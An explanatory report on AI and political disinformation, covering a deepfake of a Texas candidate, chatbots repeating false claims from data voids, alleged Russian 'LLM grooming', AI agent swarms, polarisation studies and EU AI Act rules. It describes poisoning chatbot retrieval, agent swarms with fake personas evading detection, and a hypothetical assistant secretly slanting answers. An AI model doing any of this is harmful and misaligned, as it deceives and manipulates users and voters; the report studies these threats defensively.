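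Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, concluded that the videos were probably AI-generated, and a detection tool put the likelihood above 99%. The videos spread despite their flaws. Lewis called them "very bad AI", and Lead Stories noticed a monotone voice and lips that didn't match the words.

The morning after the videos appeared, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary that Google puts above its search results, though the pages it cited didn't mention the accusation. An accusation did exist by then, so a plain "no" would also have been wrong. A good answer would have been that the accusation came from an unverified account and that no established news outlet had confirmed it.

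Lead Stories and NewsGuard quickly published fact-checks, both on 21 October. X removed the original posts and suspended the account, but *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report published by MPR News, found copies still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares. Google and Microsoft didn't respond to NewsGuard, so it is unclear how many users got the false answer or for how long.

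Storm-1516 targeted two other Democratic candidates for the Senate, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Troy Jackson in Maine, by dubbing synthetic voices over real local news broadcasts. One clip attributed claims to Haya Akbik, a former intern of Brown's, who told the Associated Press that the claims were "completely made up".

Talarico beat the Republican Ken Paxton, as CBS News projected in *James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026). Elliott (2026) noted in *Talarico Wins Texas Senate Race* that no Democrat had won a statewide race in Texas since 1994. Nobody has published a measurement of how many votes the videos changed. Talarico's victory doesn't show that they changed none, because he could have lost some votes because of them and still won in a year when Democrats did well across the country.

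Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the 850,000 views each came from a different Texas voter, and that one in 50 of those voters changed sides. The videos would then have moved 1,700 votes, enough to decide only an extremely close race. The true number could be smaller, since most people who follow partisan accounts have already chosen a side. It could also be larger if the story spread through private messages or chatbots, where nobody measured its reach.

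### How a data void forms

A data void is a subject on which little reliable information exists yet, so false claims dominate search results and chatbot answers. The Talarico case appears to have followed this usual pattern.

1. Someone makes a false claim about a subject that reliable sources have never covered. Journalists don't write articles to say that nobody has accused a teacher of a crime, so before 20 October there was nothing to contradict the story.

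2. Other accounts and websites repeat the claim, which gives a search tool more pages to find.

3. A user asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot sends a query to a search tool, which returns the closest matches, and at this stage most of them are copies of the claim.

4. The model turns those pages into a fluent answer. Unless it checks who published them, or warns that it found very little, the user can't tell this answer from a well-sourced one.

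5. Reporters and fact-checkers publish their own articles. Later searches find those too, and the answers usually improve.

Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News on 21 October and found no established outlet reporting the accusation. The accusation most likely reached Gemini and Copilot through live search, because developers don't retrain a model overnight. AI Overview is harder to explain, because the pages it cited had nothing to do with the claim. It may have used a page it didn't cite, or picked up the accusation from the wording of the question.

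Some information gaps never close by themselves. Lawfare gives the example of false stories about a Danish F-16 pilot who doesn't exist. No honest reporter would write about the pilot without first hearing the rumour, so at first the only coverage comes from the people who invented it.

News publishers can unintentionally widen the gap. Drozdiak points out that many mainstream outlets block AI companies from copying their pages, for copyright reasons, while propaganda sites have strong reasons to allow it. Chatbots may also draw directly on state media when little else is available, a trend that the Global Disinformation Index described in October 2026.

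A void that lasts only a day can still matter during voting. Early voting in Texas had just opened on 21 October, so a voter who asked a chatbot that day could have cast a ballot before reading any correction.

### Whether the Pravda network writes for machines

The Talarico claim reached chatbots within a day, though the operators may not have planned that. The Pravda network, a much larger Russian effort, may be targeting chatbots deliberately. It is a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites that publish pro-Kremlin claims in bulk. Pulse Z, citing ISD, reports that the network's output grew from about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 to as many as 23,000.

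Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported NewsGuard's March 2025 argument that the network aimed to influence chatbots' answers rather than persuade readers directly, a tactic known as LLM grooming. When NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network, they repeated the claims as fact about a third of the time, often citing Pravda articles.

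The operators publish 23,000 articles a day, more than anyone could read, though a search index can hold them all. This volume is the main reason to suspect a plan. But they could also be trying to fill ordinary search results or impress their sponsors with a big number, and automatic copying costs so little that they may not need much of a reason.

The rival explanation is that chatbots cite the Pravda network mostly by accident, on subjects that better sources have neglected. If that is right, the uneven quality of information online is a bigger danger than foreign manipulation of AI, and trustworthy reporting on neglected subjects would do more good than hunting for Russian websites. The evidence for this view is preliminary. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) asked whether Russia was really grooming AI or the world was "in the middle of a moral panic". The Council on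 Foreign Relations is similarly unsure whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or reached them by chance.

NewsGuard asked about false claims that the network had already published. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but good sources on those subjects are likely to be scarce, so the one-third figure doesn't measure how often someone with an ordinary question about the war would get a Russian falsehood.

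ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek broader questions about the invasion of Ukraine in five languages, and almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. This figure is lower, but it measures something different. The chatbots cited these sources more often when the question was slanted towards Russia or concerned Ukraine's conscription of civilians. A slanted question contains words that Russian outlets use, so a search tool will tend to find those outlets even if nobody has groomed it. An answer can also cite a Russian source just to report what Russia says.

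A July 2026 study by the research laboratory CASM Technology, published by the think tank Demos, examined a different Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of Wagner, founded this fake human rights organisation, which has often republished Storm-1516's videos. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles, according to Euronews (2026). Chatbots cited its falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries, about one in six, although the United States and the European Union have both sanctioned the foundation.

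According to Drozdiak, the study found that Russian actors deliberately targeted chatbots. The share of bad answers can't prove that, because it would be the same whether the foundation wrote for machines or for people. Carl Miller, a co-founder of the Demos research unit behind CASM, called the foundation's claims "lurid" and said they had no place in mainstream discourse. Serious outlets therefore probably had little reason to mention them, which again suggests a data void.

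Later tests used different questions each time, so they don't show a clear trend. NewsGuard found in January 2026 that 11 leading AI tools repeated false claims on controversial subjects more than 28% of the time. In August, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR ran a test using false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots debunked most of the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

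Two months after that fairly good result, Gemini and Copilot failed on the accusation against Talarico. The most likely reason is that the accusation was less than a day old, whereas stories already known as foreign propaganda have usually been fact-checked. Chatbots may be getting better at handling older false claims but still handle new ones poorly.

An experiment could test whether chatbots repeat a false claim because many pages carry it or because no reliable source contradicts it. Researchers could invent harmless false claims, publish each on between one and a thousand obscure pages, and publish corrections to half the claims on a reputable site. If extra copies made chatbots repeat a claim even when a correction existed, flooding the web would be effective in its own right. If the copies mattered only without a correction, publishing corrections would be enough to protect users.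 The experiment would not show what the people behind Pravda intended.

### Swarms of AI agents

Researchers warned in the journal *Science* in 2026 that swarms of AI agents could offer another way around the problem of reaching an audience. An agent is an AI system that can take a series of actions towards a goal, such as opening an account, joining a discussion and answering replies, without a person approving each one. Each agent in a swarm would have its own persona, coordinate with the others and adapt to how people react.

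Ordinary bots follow a script, like the 15 that reposted the Talarico accusation. A swarm of 15 AI agents could instead spend months in a small town's online group, talking about schools and roadworks, before several of them expressed the same view of a candidate. Other members would then think that people like themselves held that view. No post would have to go viral, because the audience would already be in the group.

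Only parts of this exist outside the laboratory.

| Ability | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Holding a persona | Seen in a real operation: people linked to the People's Mojahedin used Claude to impersonate an activist in live conversations. GoLaxy's files admit difficulty in creating convincing accounts |
| Coordinating | Common in real operations, but with scripts or human direction. In simulations, agents with a shared goal have boosted one another's posts without step-by-step orders |
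| Adapting to reactions | In experiments, AI has picked the reply with the highest predicted effect. In known operations, people still do most of the adjusting |
| Running a whole campaign unaided | Mostly forecast. GoLaxy's automatic posting was largely still in testing |
| Shifting the opinions of a whole community | Forecast |

The people in simulations are usually language models too, so simulations can show that agents coordinate, but not that real residents of a small town would believe those agents.

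Bret Schafer of ISD worries about how easily agents can run an entire campaign, from studying the audience to distributing the content, though Drozdiak, who quotes him, describes no operation known to have done this. Gordon writes that most pro-Kremlin bots are now chatbots programmed with Russian narratives. Even if that is true, chatbots that each repeat their instructions aren't a swarm, because they don't work together or learn from how people respond.

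The parts are developing separately, and current models look technically capable of everything in the table. Keeping hundreds of accounts active for months on platforms that try to remove them may be harder than writing their posts.

### How well platforms catch fake accounts

Nobody knows what share of fake accounts platforms catch, because a platform can count the accounts it removes but not the ones it misses. If it removes 1,000 and misses 100, it has caught 91%. If it misses 19,000, it has caught 5%, but its public report would look the same. Outsiders could get a better estimate by creating test accounts and seeing how many survive.

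The fake Lewis account existed for about a month before it posted the accusation. X suspended it fairly quickly, within about a day of the post, but by then the videos had been seen hundreds of thousands of times. A platform has little basis for suspending an account that has done nothing suspicious, and patient operators of a swarm would take advantage of that.

Platforms have long looked for accounts that post the same words at the same time. Language models weaken this signal by varying the wording, as they do with form letters. It is harder to disguise when accounts were created, which ones repost each other and what they shared in the past. Linvill connected the Talarico videos to Storm-1516 through what the accounts had previously shared.

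Some accounts with a record of sharing the operation's fakes were still active in October 2026. Some of them may belong to real people who enjoy such stories, and a platform can't easily ban users for being gullible or partisan.

The copies of the Talarico video that stayed online should have been easier to catch than posts that agents write fresh each time. Software can match a known video even when a new account uploads it, but with newly written posts there would be no known file to match.

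## Whether influence operations polarise a population

An influence operation that avoids removal and finds an audience must still change how those people see one another to polarise them. Measuring that change requires an experiment or repeated surveys of the same people, and there are few of either.

### Disagreement and dislike

Issue polarisation is a widening gap between what two groups want, for example on taxes or immigration. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Either can change without the other. The University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes* points out that two people can hold nearly identical views on immigration and still see each other as a threat.

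The usual measure of affective polarisation is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A person's score is their rating of their own party minus their rating of the other party. Here are four sets of ratings from an invented voter.

| Invented voter | Own party | Other party | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| After coming to dislike the other side more | 70 | 25 | 45 |
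| After growing fonder of their own side | 85 | 40 | 45 |
| After souring on both sides | 55 | 25 | 30 |

In the last row, the voter rates the other party 15 points lower than at the start, but the score hasn't changed, so researchers need to look at both ratings.

In the United States, nearly all the rise in polarisation has come from growing dislike of the other party. According to the University of Arizona, Americans rated their own party at about 70 in both 1978 and 2024, while their rating of the other party fell from 48 to 20.6. Part of that fall comes from a change in method, because people give harsher ratings online than to a live interviewer. Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) uses only interviews and puts the 2024 figure at 26, which would mean that the change in method accounts for about a fifth of the apparent fall. It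 also warns against reading low ratings as hatred, and notes that people asked about a party may be thinking of its leaders rather than its ordinary supporters.

AI played no part in most of this decline, and much of it happened before social media. A foreign operation would add to an existing trend, which makes its contribution hard to detect.

### What exposure to Russian trolls changed

The Internet Research Agency's campaign on Twitter is the foreign operation whose effects researchers have studied most closely. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American users several times during the 2016 election campaign and collected the posts from every account those users followed. The data show which posts could have appeared in a user's timeline, but not which ones the user read.

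The researchers estimate that 32 million American users could have seen at least one of the agency's posts in the eight months before the election. But 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month, the average timeline contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. If exposure was as concentrated in that month as in the whole period, the least exposed 90% of users had an average of about one Russian post in their timelines every 11 days.

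The people most exposed to the posts were also unlikely to be converted by them. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many of the posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did, and most presumably already preferred Donald Trump.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's views on eight issues, their vote, or how far apart they thought Trump and Hillary Clinton were. For 17 of the 18 outcomes on issues and polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 SD. There could still be a modest effect, since 0.2 SD is more than half the effect of one overt chatbot conversation about universal basic income. Their best estimate for the vote was 0.18 percentage points against Trump, ranging from 1.15 points against to 0.78 in favour. Trump won the three decisive states, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, by between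 0.2 and 0.8 points, so the study can't entirely rule out an effect large enough to matter.

That study measured how far apart people thought the candidates were, but not how warmly they felt towards the other side. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) measured warmth in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats in October and November 2017, and used Twitter's records to identify who had liked, followed or otherwise encountered the agency's accounts. They found no significant effect on any of six outcomes, including the feeling thermometer and whether people would be unhappy if a relative married someone from the other party. People who already followed mainly their own side's politicians and commentators were the most likely to interact with these accounts.

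The main analysis included only 44 people who first encountered the trolls between the two surveys. Suppose changes in individual thermometer ratings between surveys had a standard deviation of 15 points. The average change for 44 people would then have a margin of error of about ±4.4 points (1.96 × 15 ÷ √44), so the study could easily have missed a real fall of two or three points. Bail and colleagues got the same result when they counted more people as exposed. Even so, the evidence that the agency didn't make Americans dislike each other is weaker than the evidence that it didn't change their votes.

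Both studies are observational, because nobody could ethically assign people to receive Russian propaganda during an election. For some evidence on the other side, *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper that found changes in the frequency and tone of people's tweets after the agency's bots contacted them. That result is also described as a correlation.

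The agency's staff did this work years before ChatGPT, so the studies can't show what an operation with language models would achieve. AI would let the same staff write far more, but a shortage of text doesn't explain why 90% of users saw almost nothing. Most exposure came through retweets by accounts that people already followed, and producing more text wouldn't change whom they follow. Chatbots and local online groups could spread exposure more widely because they also reach people who follow no partisan accounts. A total such as 32 million doesn't show how exposure was distributed, so assessments of AI operations need to measure that too.

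A campaign could divide people by raising hostility towards the other side, inflaming both sides of a dispute, making extreme views look common, or weakening trust in all evidence.

### Raising hostility towards the other side

Posts can raise hostility only if readers pick up contempt for some opponents and extend it to the whole group. The best evidence that this happens comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2024. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. They first reported the study in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published it in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

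A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. Posts with at least four counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed. The extension pushed these posts far down one group's feeds for a week. It added about 11 more a day to another group's feeds, taking them from other participants' feeds and matching them to each person's politics. Each group had a control group with an unchanged feed.

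People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party's supporters than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both margins of error only just exclude zero. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

These results don't contradict the studies of Russian trolls. Eleven extra hostile posts a day is far more than almost anyone saw from the Internet Research Agency. The extension also controlled the feed directly, which a platform's owner can do but a foreign operator can't. If an operation managed to show that many extra posts to 1% of a country's users, and each user's rating of the other party fell by 2.5 degrees, the average among all users would fall by 0.025 degrees. American ratings of the other party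 have fallen by about half a degree a year since 1978, so that drop equals roughly three weeks of the existing trend.

A false accusation may do lasting damage to a politician's reputation, even among readers who later learn that it was false. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, a systematic review, describes experiments by the political scientist Emily Thorson in which misinformation still affected people's attitudes after it was corrected, an effect she calls a "belief echo". But a lower opinion of one politician would count as polarisation only if readers blamed the whole party.

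### Inflaming both sides of a dispute

The campaign behind the two opposing rallies in Houston tried to inflame both sides. Such a campaign divides a population only if its material makes people on each side angrier or more extreme, and they stay that way after seeing it.

In the experiment on X, people shown extra hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale while scrolling, and their sadness about 4 points higher. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on either emotion in the survey after the experiment.

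The evidence is mixed on whether people become more extreme when they see the other side's views. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* found few such "boomerang" effects. In an earlier field experiment, Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow a bot that reposted opposing politicians and commentators, and the results suggested that this can increase polarisation. In a small study of defence spending by Wise and colleagues, many people hardened their views when a chatbot appealed to values they didn't share. The same researchers note that factual corrections rarely backfire in large replications. An operator who wants to harden opinion would therefore probably do better with insults and moral challenges than with facts.

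Surveys of average opinion could miss an influence operation that polarises only a small group. If a campaign makes 500 people in a large country angry enough to bring guns to a rally, national averages will not noticeably change, but the consequences could be serious. Police and local reporters are more likely to detect such a group than a survey of 1,500 people is.

### Making extreme views look common

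Most people can't check what millions of strangers believe, so they judge from what they see. *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, quotes the researcher Renée DiResta, who says that fake likes and shares make a position look more widely supported than it is. This false impression divides people only if it changes how they feel about the group that supposedly holds the view.

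Partisans do misjudge each other. For *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues asked 500 Americans how a typical member of the other party would answer six questions about buying environmentally friendly products. Republicans' own answers averaged 3.7 on a five-point scale, which is moderately supportive, but Democrats expected them to be opposed. Republicans judged Democrats much more accurately. People whose guesses became more accurate after they talked to a chatbot representing the other party also tended to feel warmer towards that party. This suggests that false impressions contribute to dislike, but something else about the conversation could explain both changes, because the researchers didn't control whose beliefs became more accurate.

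That experiment does not show where the false impressions came from. Domestic politicians, news coverage and ordinary partisan posts could all have produced them. Eady and colleagues found no sign that Russian posts made the candidates seem further apart.

A foreign operation can change what people talk about, at least briefly. In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Darren Linvill, Patrick Warren and their colleagues followed 11 false stories from Storm-1516 about luxuries that Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, or his wife had supposedly bought. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and yachts together before the operation claimed that he had bought some, so the researchers could attribute the sudden rise in such mentions to the story. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix that each story made up, on average, about 8% of all posts on X about Zelenskyy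 in the week after its release.

That is a large share for an invented story, but counting keywords doesn't separate believers from people mocking or debunking it. The 11 stories were also well documented and had distinctive keywords, so Storm-1516's less memorable stories may have done much worse.

Linvill argues that a campaign can work without changing anyone's mind, because policymakers may mistake online conversation for public opinion. The flood of emails to the air-quality board in Los Angeles relied on the same mistake. A legislator who sees thousands of posts about Ukrainian corruption might conclude that voters are turning against military aid, even if polls show no change.

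### AI conversations that reduce hostility

The same technology can make people warmer towards their opponents. Participants in the study by Lira Luttges and colleagues rated the other party 4.3 points higher after ten minutes with the chatbot that represented it. In a separate experiment with Democrats only, those who talked to a "Republican" chatbot rated Republicans at 29, compared with 17 for those who discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot or played a video game.

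AI also makes people more willing to talk across party lines. In one experiment, people chose between a three-minute conversation with a human or AI partner from the other party and some time thinking about their own death. On average, they found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death if the partner was human, and 5.1 minutes if it was an AI. In another experiment, 67% of people who had just talked to the other party's chatbot chose a real conversation with an opponent, compared with 61% of the control group.

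*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,983 Americans discussed an issue they cared about with a chatbot. The chatbot posed as a member of their own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed. Affective polarisation fell most, by 5.3 points, when the chatbot came from the other party but agreed with the participant. It also fell by 3.1 points when a chatbot from the participant's own party disagreed, but mainly because people felt colder towards their own side, which lowers the score even if they feel no warmer towards the other.

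None of these conversations changed people's own positions on the issue, so a chatbot can reduce dislike without winning an argument.

| What people experienced | Warmth towards the other side | What happened later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A week of extra hostile posts on X | 2.5 degrees colder | Not measured |
| A week with far fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer | Not measured |
| A chat with an opponent's chatbot that agreed with them | 4.3 degrees warmer | No clear difference after at least four weeks |
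| A chat about the environment with an opponent's chatbot (Democrats only) | 12 degrees warmer | In a repeat experiment, most of the effect had gone within a week |

Researchers often express such effects as years of rising animosity. Lira Luttges and colleagues equate their 4.3 points with reversing eight years of it, which makes a short-lived change sound historic. Harmful effects call for the same caution, because if warmth from a pleasant conversation disappears within weeks, coldness from a week of hostile posts may too, unless the posts continue.

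False beliefs may be easier to change permanently than dislike of the other party. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that a conversation with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average among people who had endorsed it, and that the effect had not faded two months later. This may be because people keep encountering reasons to dislike the other party in daily life, while few hear new rebuttals to the facts that undermined their conspiracy theory.

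Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions decides which way it pushes users. Even when the researchers asked the chatbots only to play a typical party member, the "Republican" one was less favourable to green products than real Republicans, and the "Democratic" one was more favourable than real Democrats. Both caricatures were mild enough that conversations still improved accuracy overall. An operator could create much worse caricatures, for example with a persona that insults the user and claims to speak for the whole party. These experiments didn't test such a persona, so its effect on hostility is unknown.

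### Weakening trust in all evidence

A campaign can also try to convince people that nothing they see is reliable. To succeed, it has to get people who know that some videos are fake to suspect the particular video they are watching, and then to doubt true reports as well. *How AI Threatens Democracy* (Kreps and Kriner, 2023) warns that AI-generated material could increase mistrust, which could in turn polarise society.

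Evidence for the mistrust is reasonably good. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in the UK a faked video of Barack Obama. More of them were left uncertain than were deceived, and the uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media. Politicians can exploit such doubt. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found that politicians could gain support by dismissing true written reports of a scandal as misinformation, though this didn't work against video evidence.

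The last step, from mistrust to polarisation, has much less support. If everyone doubted everything equally, people would know less but might be no more polarised. Polarisation requires each side to dismiss the evidence that hurts it and keep the rest. That is plausible, since people already prefer convenient facts, but neither experiment measured how political groups felt about each other.

### Romania's annulled election

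On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a nationalist whom most polls had put in single digits, came first in the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. He had campaigned mainly on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. On 4 December, the president declassified intelligence files that described about 25,000 coordinated TikTok accounts, paid influencers and cyberattacks on election systems, and suggested Russian involvement. Two days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

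The court mentioned the opaque use of AI in the campaign but didn't explain what AI had contributed. Most of what the files described, such as dormant accounts that suddenly became active and influencers who followed a script, didn't require generative AI. TikTok's recommendation system, a different kind of AI, probably mattered more because it determined how many people saw the videos.

The court asked whether the contest had been fair and lawful, so it didn't have to show that the campaign changed the result. Undeclared funding and covert promotion can make a contest unfair even if they change no votes. Showing that the campaign was decisive would require an estimate of how many votes it gained, and the files contained none. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, so he would have missed the run-off without the campaign only if it had gained him roughly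 that many.

Other evidence makes it harder to credit Russia with Georgescu's success. Romanian journalists reported that the mainstream National Liberal Party had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns in the files, which ended up helping Georgescu. The authorities barred him from the rerun in May 2025, but another nationalist, George Simion, won 41% in its first round before losing the run-off to Nicușor Dan. The EEAS lists Romania among the countries whose elections Russia targeted in 2025, so the rerun wasn't free of interference either. Still, Simion's result suggests that many voters already wanted a candidate like Georgescu.

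The Romanian case is therefore strong evidence that a covert campaign can lead a court to cancel an election, but weak evidence that AI or Russia changed how Romanians voted. It is even weaker evidence about polarisation, because neither the files nor the ruling measured how Romanians felt about one another. The annulment may have divided them more than the videos did, since it gave Georgescu's supporters a reason to believe the state had taken away their victory.

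### Whether warnings do damage of their own

Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's 2016 campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Belief in its success led some people to question whether Trump was a legitimate president, and may have made others more willing to accept claims of fraud in 2020. Their data can't test this argument. But an operator who wants to weaken confidence in elections can gain from being caught if the people who expose the operation exaggerate its power.

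Experiments on warnings support part of this argument. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that warnings didn't help people spot faked political videos but made them more likely to think that real ones were fake. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch have linked alarmist accounts of disinformation to lower satisfaction with democracy and more support for restricting speech online.

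These experiments measured reactions soon after a single message, so they don't show that years of warnings have made a country less trusting. They also aren't a reason to stop warning people. Voters in Texas were better off knowing that the video about James Talarico was fake, and a brief warning before a chatbot conversation gave people some protection against persuasion.

The wording of a warning probably matters a great deal. If a warning identifies a particular video as fake and says that the accounts behind it had few real followers, readers can discard that video and keep trusting other news, but if it says only that Russia is flooding the country with AI fakes, they cannot tell which reports to doubt. OpenAI's account of the Chinese campaign against data centres mostly avoided this problem by showing the posts and reporting how little attention they got.

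## Laws and defences, and whether they keep pace

The dates of the main rules and capabilities support only part of the common complaint that AI manipulation tools develop faster than regulators can act.

| Date | Rule | What AI was doing by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Texas makes it a crime to publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election | GPT-2 writes comments on Idaho's health programme that people can't tell from human ones |
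| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes a ban on subliminal AI techniques | GPT-3 has written letters that state legislators answered |
| February 2025 | The EU's ban on manipulative AI takes effect | A month later, GPT-4o is 3.5 points more persuasive than its version of August 2024 |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin, without enforcement | A French agency is setting up about 70 fake news outlets |
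| August 2026 | EU enforcement and labelling duties begin | AI systems have beaten elite debaters at changing minds |
| October 2026 | The EU's first enforcement test concerns safety incidents at AI companies | A fake video about a Texas candidate gets 850,000 views in a day |

Legislators wrote rules promptly. Texas acted when deepfakes were still crude, and the EU proposed its AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release. Enforcement took much longer, beginning on 2 August 2026, 18 months after the ban took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The delay would have done more harm if AI had become much more persuasive in the meantime, but the experiments suggest that persuasiveness grew gradually. The gaps in the rules are a bigger problem than their timing.

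### What the EU's ban on manipulation requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans some manipulative systems. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025, but they don't bind the courts. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists four conditions from the guidelines that must all be met for the ban to apply.

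1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses techniques that are subliminal (beyond conscious awareness), purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour substantially, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The changed behaviour causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

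The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. Nobody has to have intended the manipulation.

Suppose an AI company secretly told its assistant to slant its answers against a bill on safety testing. A regulator could argue that the assistant was deceptive, because users thought they were getting neutral answers. It would be harder to show a substantial distortion, because each user might have opposed the bill anyway. Harm would be the hardest to show, because the guidelines divide it into physical, psychological and economic harm, and a voter who comes to oppose a bill doesn't obviously suffer any of these. The regulator would have to argue that the bill would otherwise have passed and then prevented an accident.

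An openly persuasive chatbot is even less likely to break the ban. The guidelines exempt "lawful persuasion", which DLA Piper (2025) describes as appealing to reason and emotions while explaining the system's objectives and how it works. A chatbot that openly opposed the bill and gave only true reasons would probably be legal, even if it left out every reason in favour.

The exemption fits the evidence badly. Under the guidelines, openness is a large part of what makes persuasion lawful, but Velez and colleagues, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found open persuasion about ten times as effective as hidden persuasion. They also expected open persuasion to be easier to regulate.

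Even false claims may fall outside the ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a generative system that misleads people by hallucinating (making things up by mistake) doesn't break the ban if its provider has warned users that this can happen. Pushing a chatbot to supply more facts tends to make it less accurate, so a chatbot that persuades this way could spread many falsehoods that count as mistakes.

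The ban does cover some political material, and could apply to an unlabelled deepfake on a matter of public interest. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that developers of general-purpose models must also build in safeguards against banned uses and prohibit their customers from engaging in them. But European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* complains that the Commission's guidelines lack concrete examples about elections, which leaves developers uncertain.

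Separate rules will apply to "high-risk" systems, including those meant to influence elections or referendums. The EU has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The rules will be narrow. Under the guidelines described in European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, a system counts only if someone specifically intended it to affect how people vote or whether they turn out. General recommendation systems that also promote political content don't count, even though they can have political influence, according to the guidelines. A chatbot built to turn the public against a bill in parliament wouldn't count either, because a bill isn't an election or a referendum.

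The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, covers messages designed to influence "a legislative or regulatory process" and requires them to name their sponsor. It includes messages a company produces in-house, so it might apply to a chatbot that argues its maker's case. The courts would have to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as an advertisement.

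### Labels and the start of enforcement

Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has had to label it. Providers also have to put machine-readable marks in generated content so that software can detect it. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that providers of systems already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the other labelling duties weren't postponed. A company that breaks the labelling rules risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to EEAS's *Safer and more transparent AI*.

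Pictures and video are easier to mark than text. A text watermark usually works by nudging the model's choice of words into a statistical pattern that a detector can recognise. Someone can weaken the pattern by having another model rewrite the text, and a person running an open-weight model can leave the watermark out. Watermarks will therefore mostly identify text from people who weren't trying to hide its origin. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text, and that experts reject claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

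Publishers must also disclose AI-written text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That exception covers most ghostwritten opinion articles. The duty probably doesn't apply to letters to officials, like those in the South Coast case, because nobody publishes them to inform the public.

Labelling a message as AI-written does little to make it less persuasive. In a 2025 experiment with about 1,600 Americans, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford found that policy messages were just as persuasive with such a label as without one. People do become more resistant when they learn that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, but the Act's labelling duties don't require a chatbot to reveal that.

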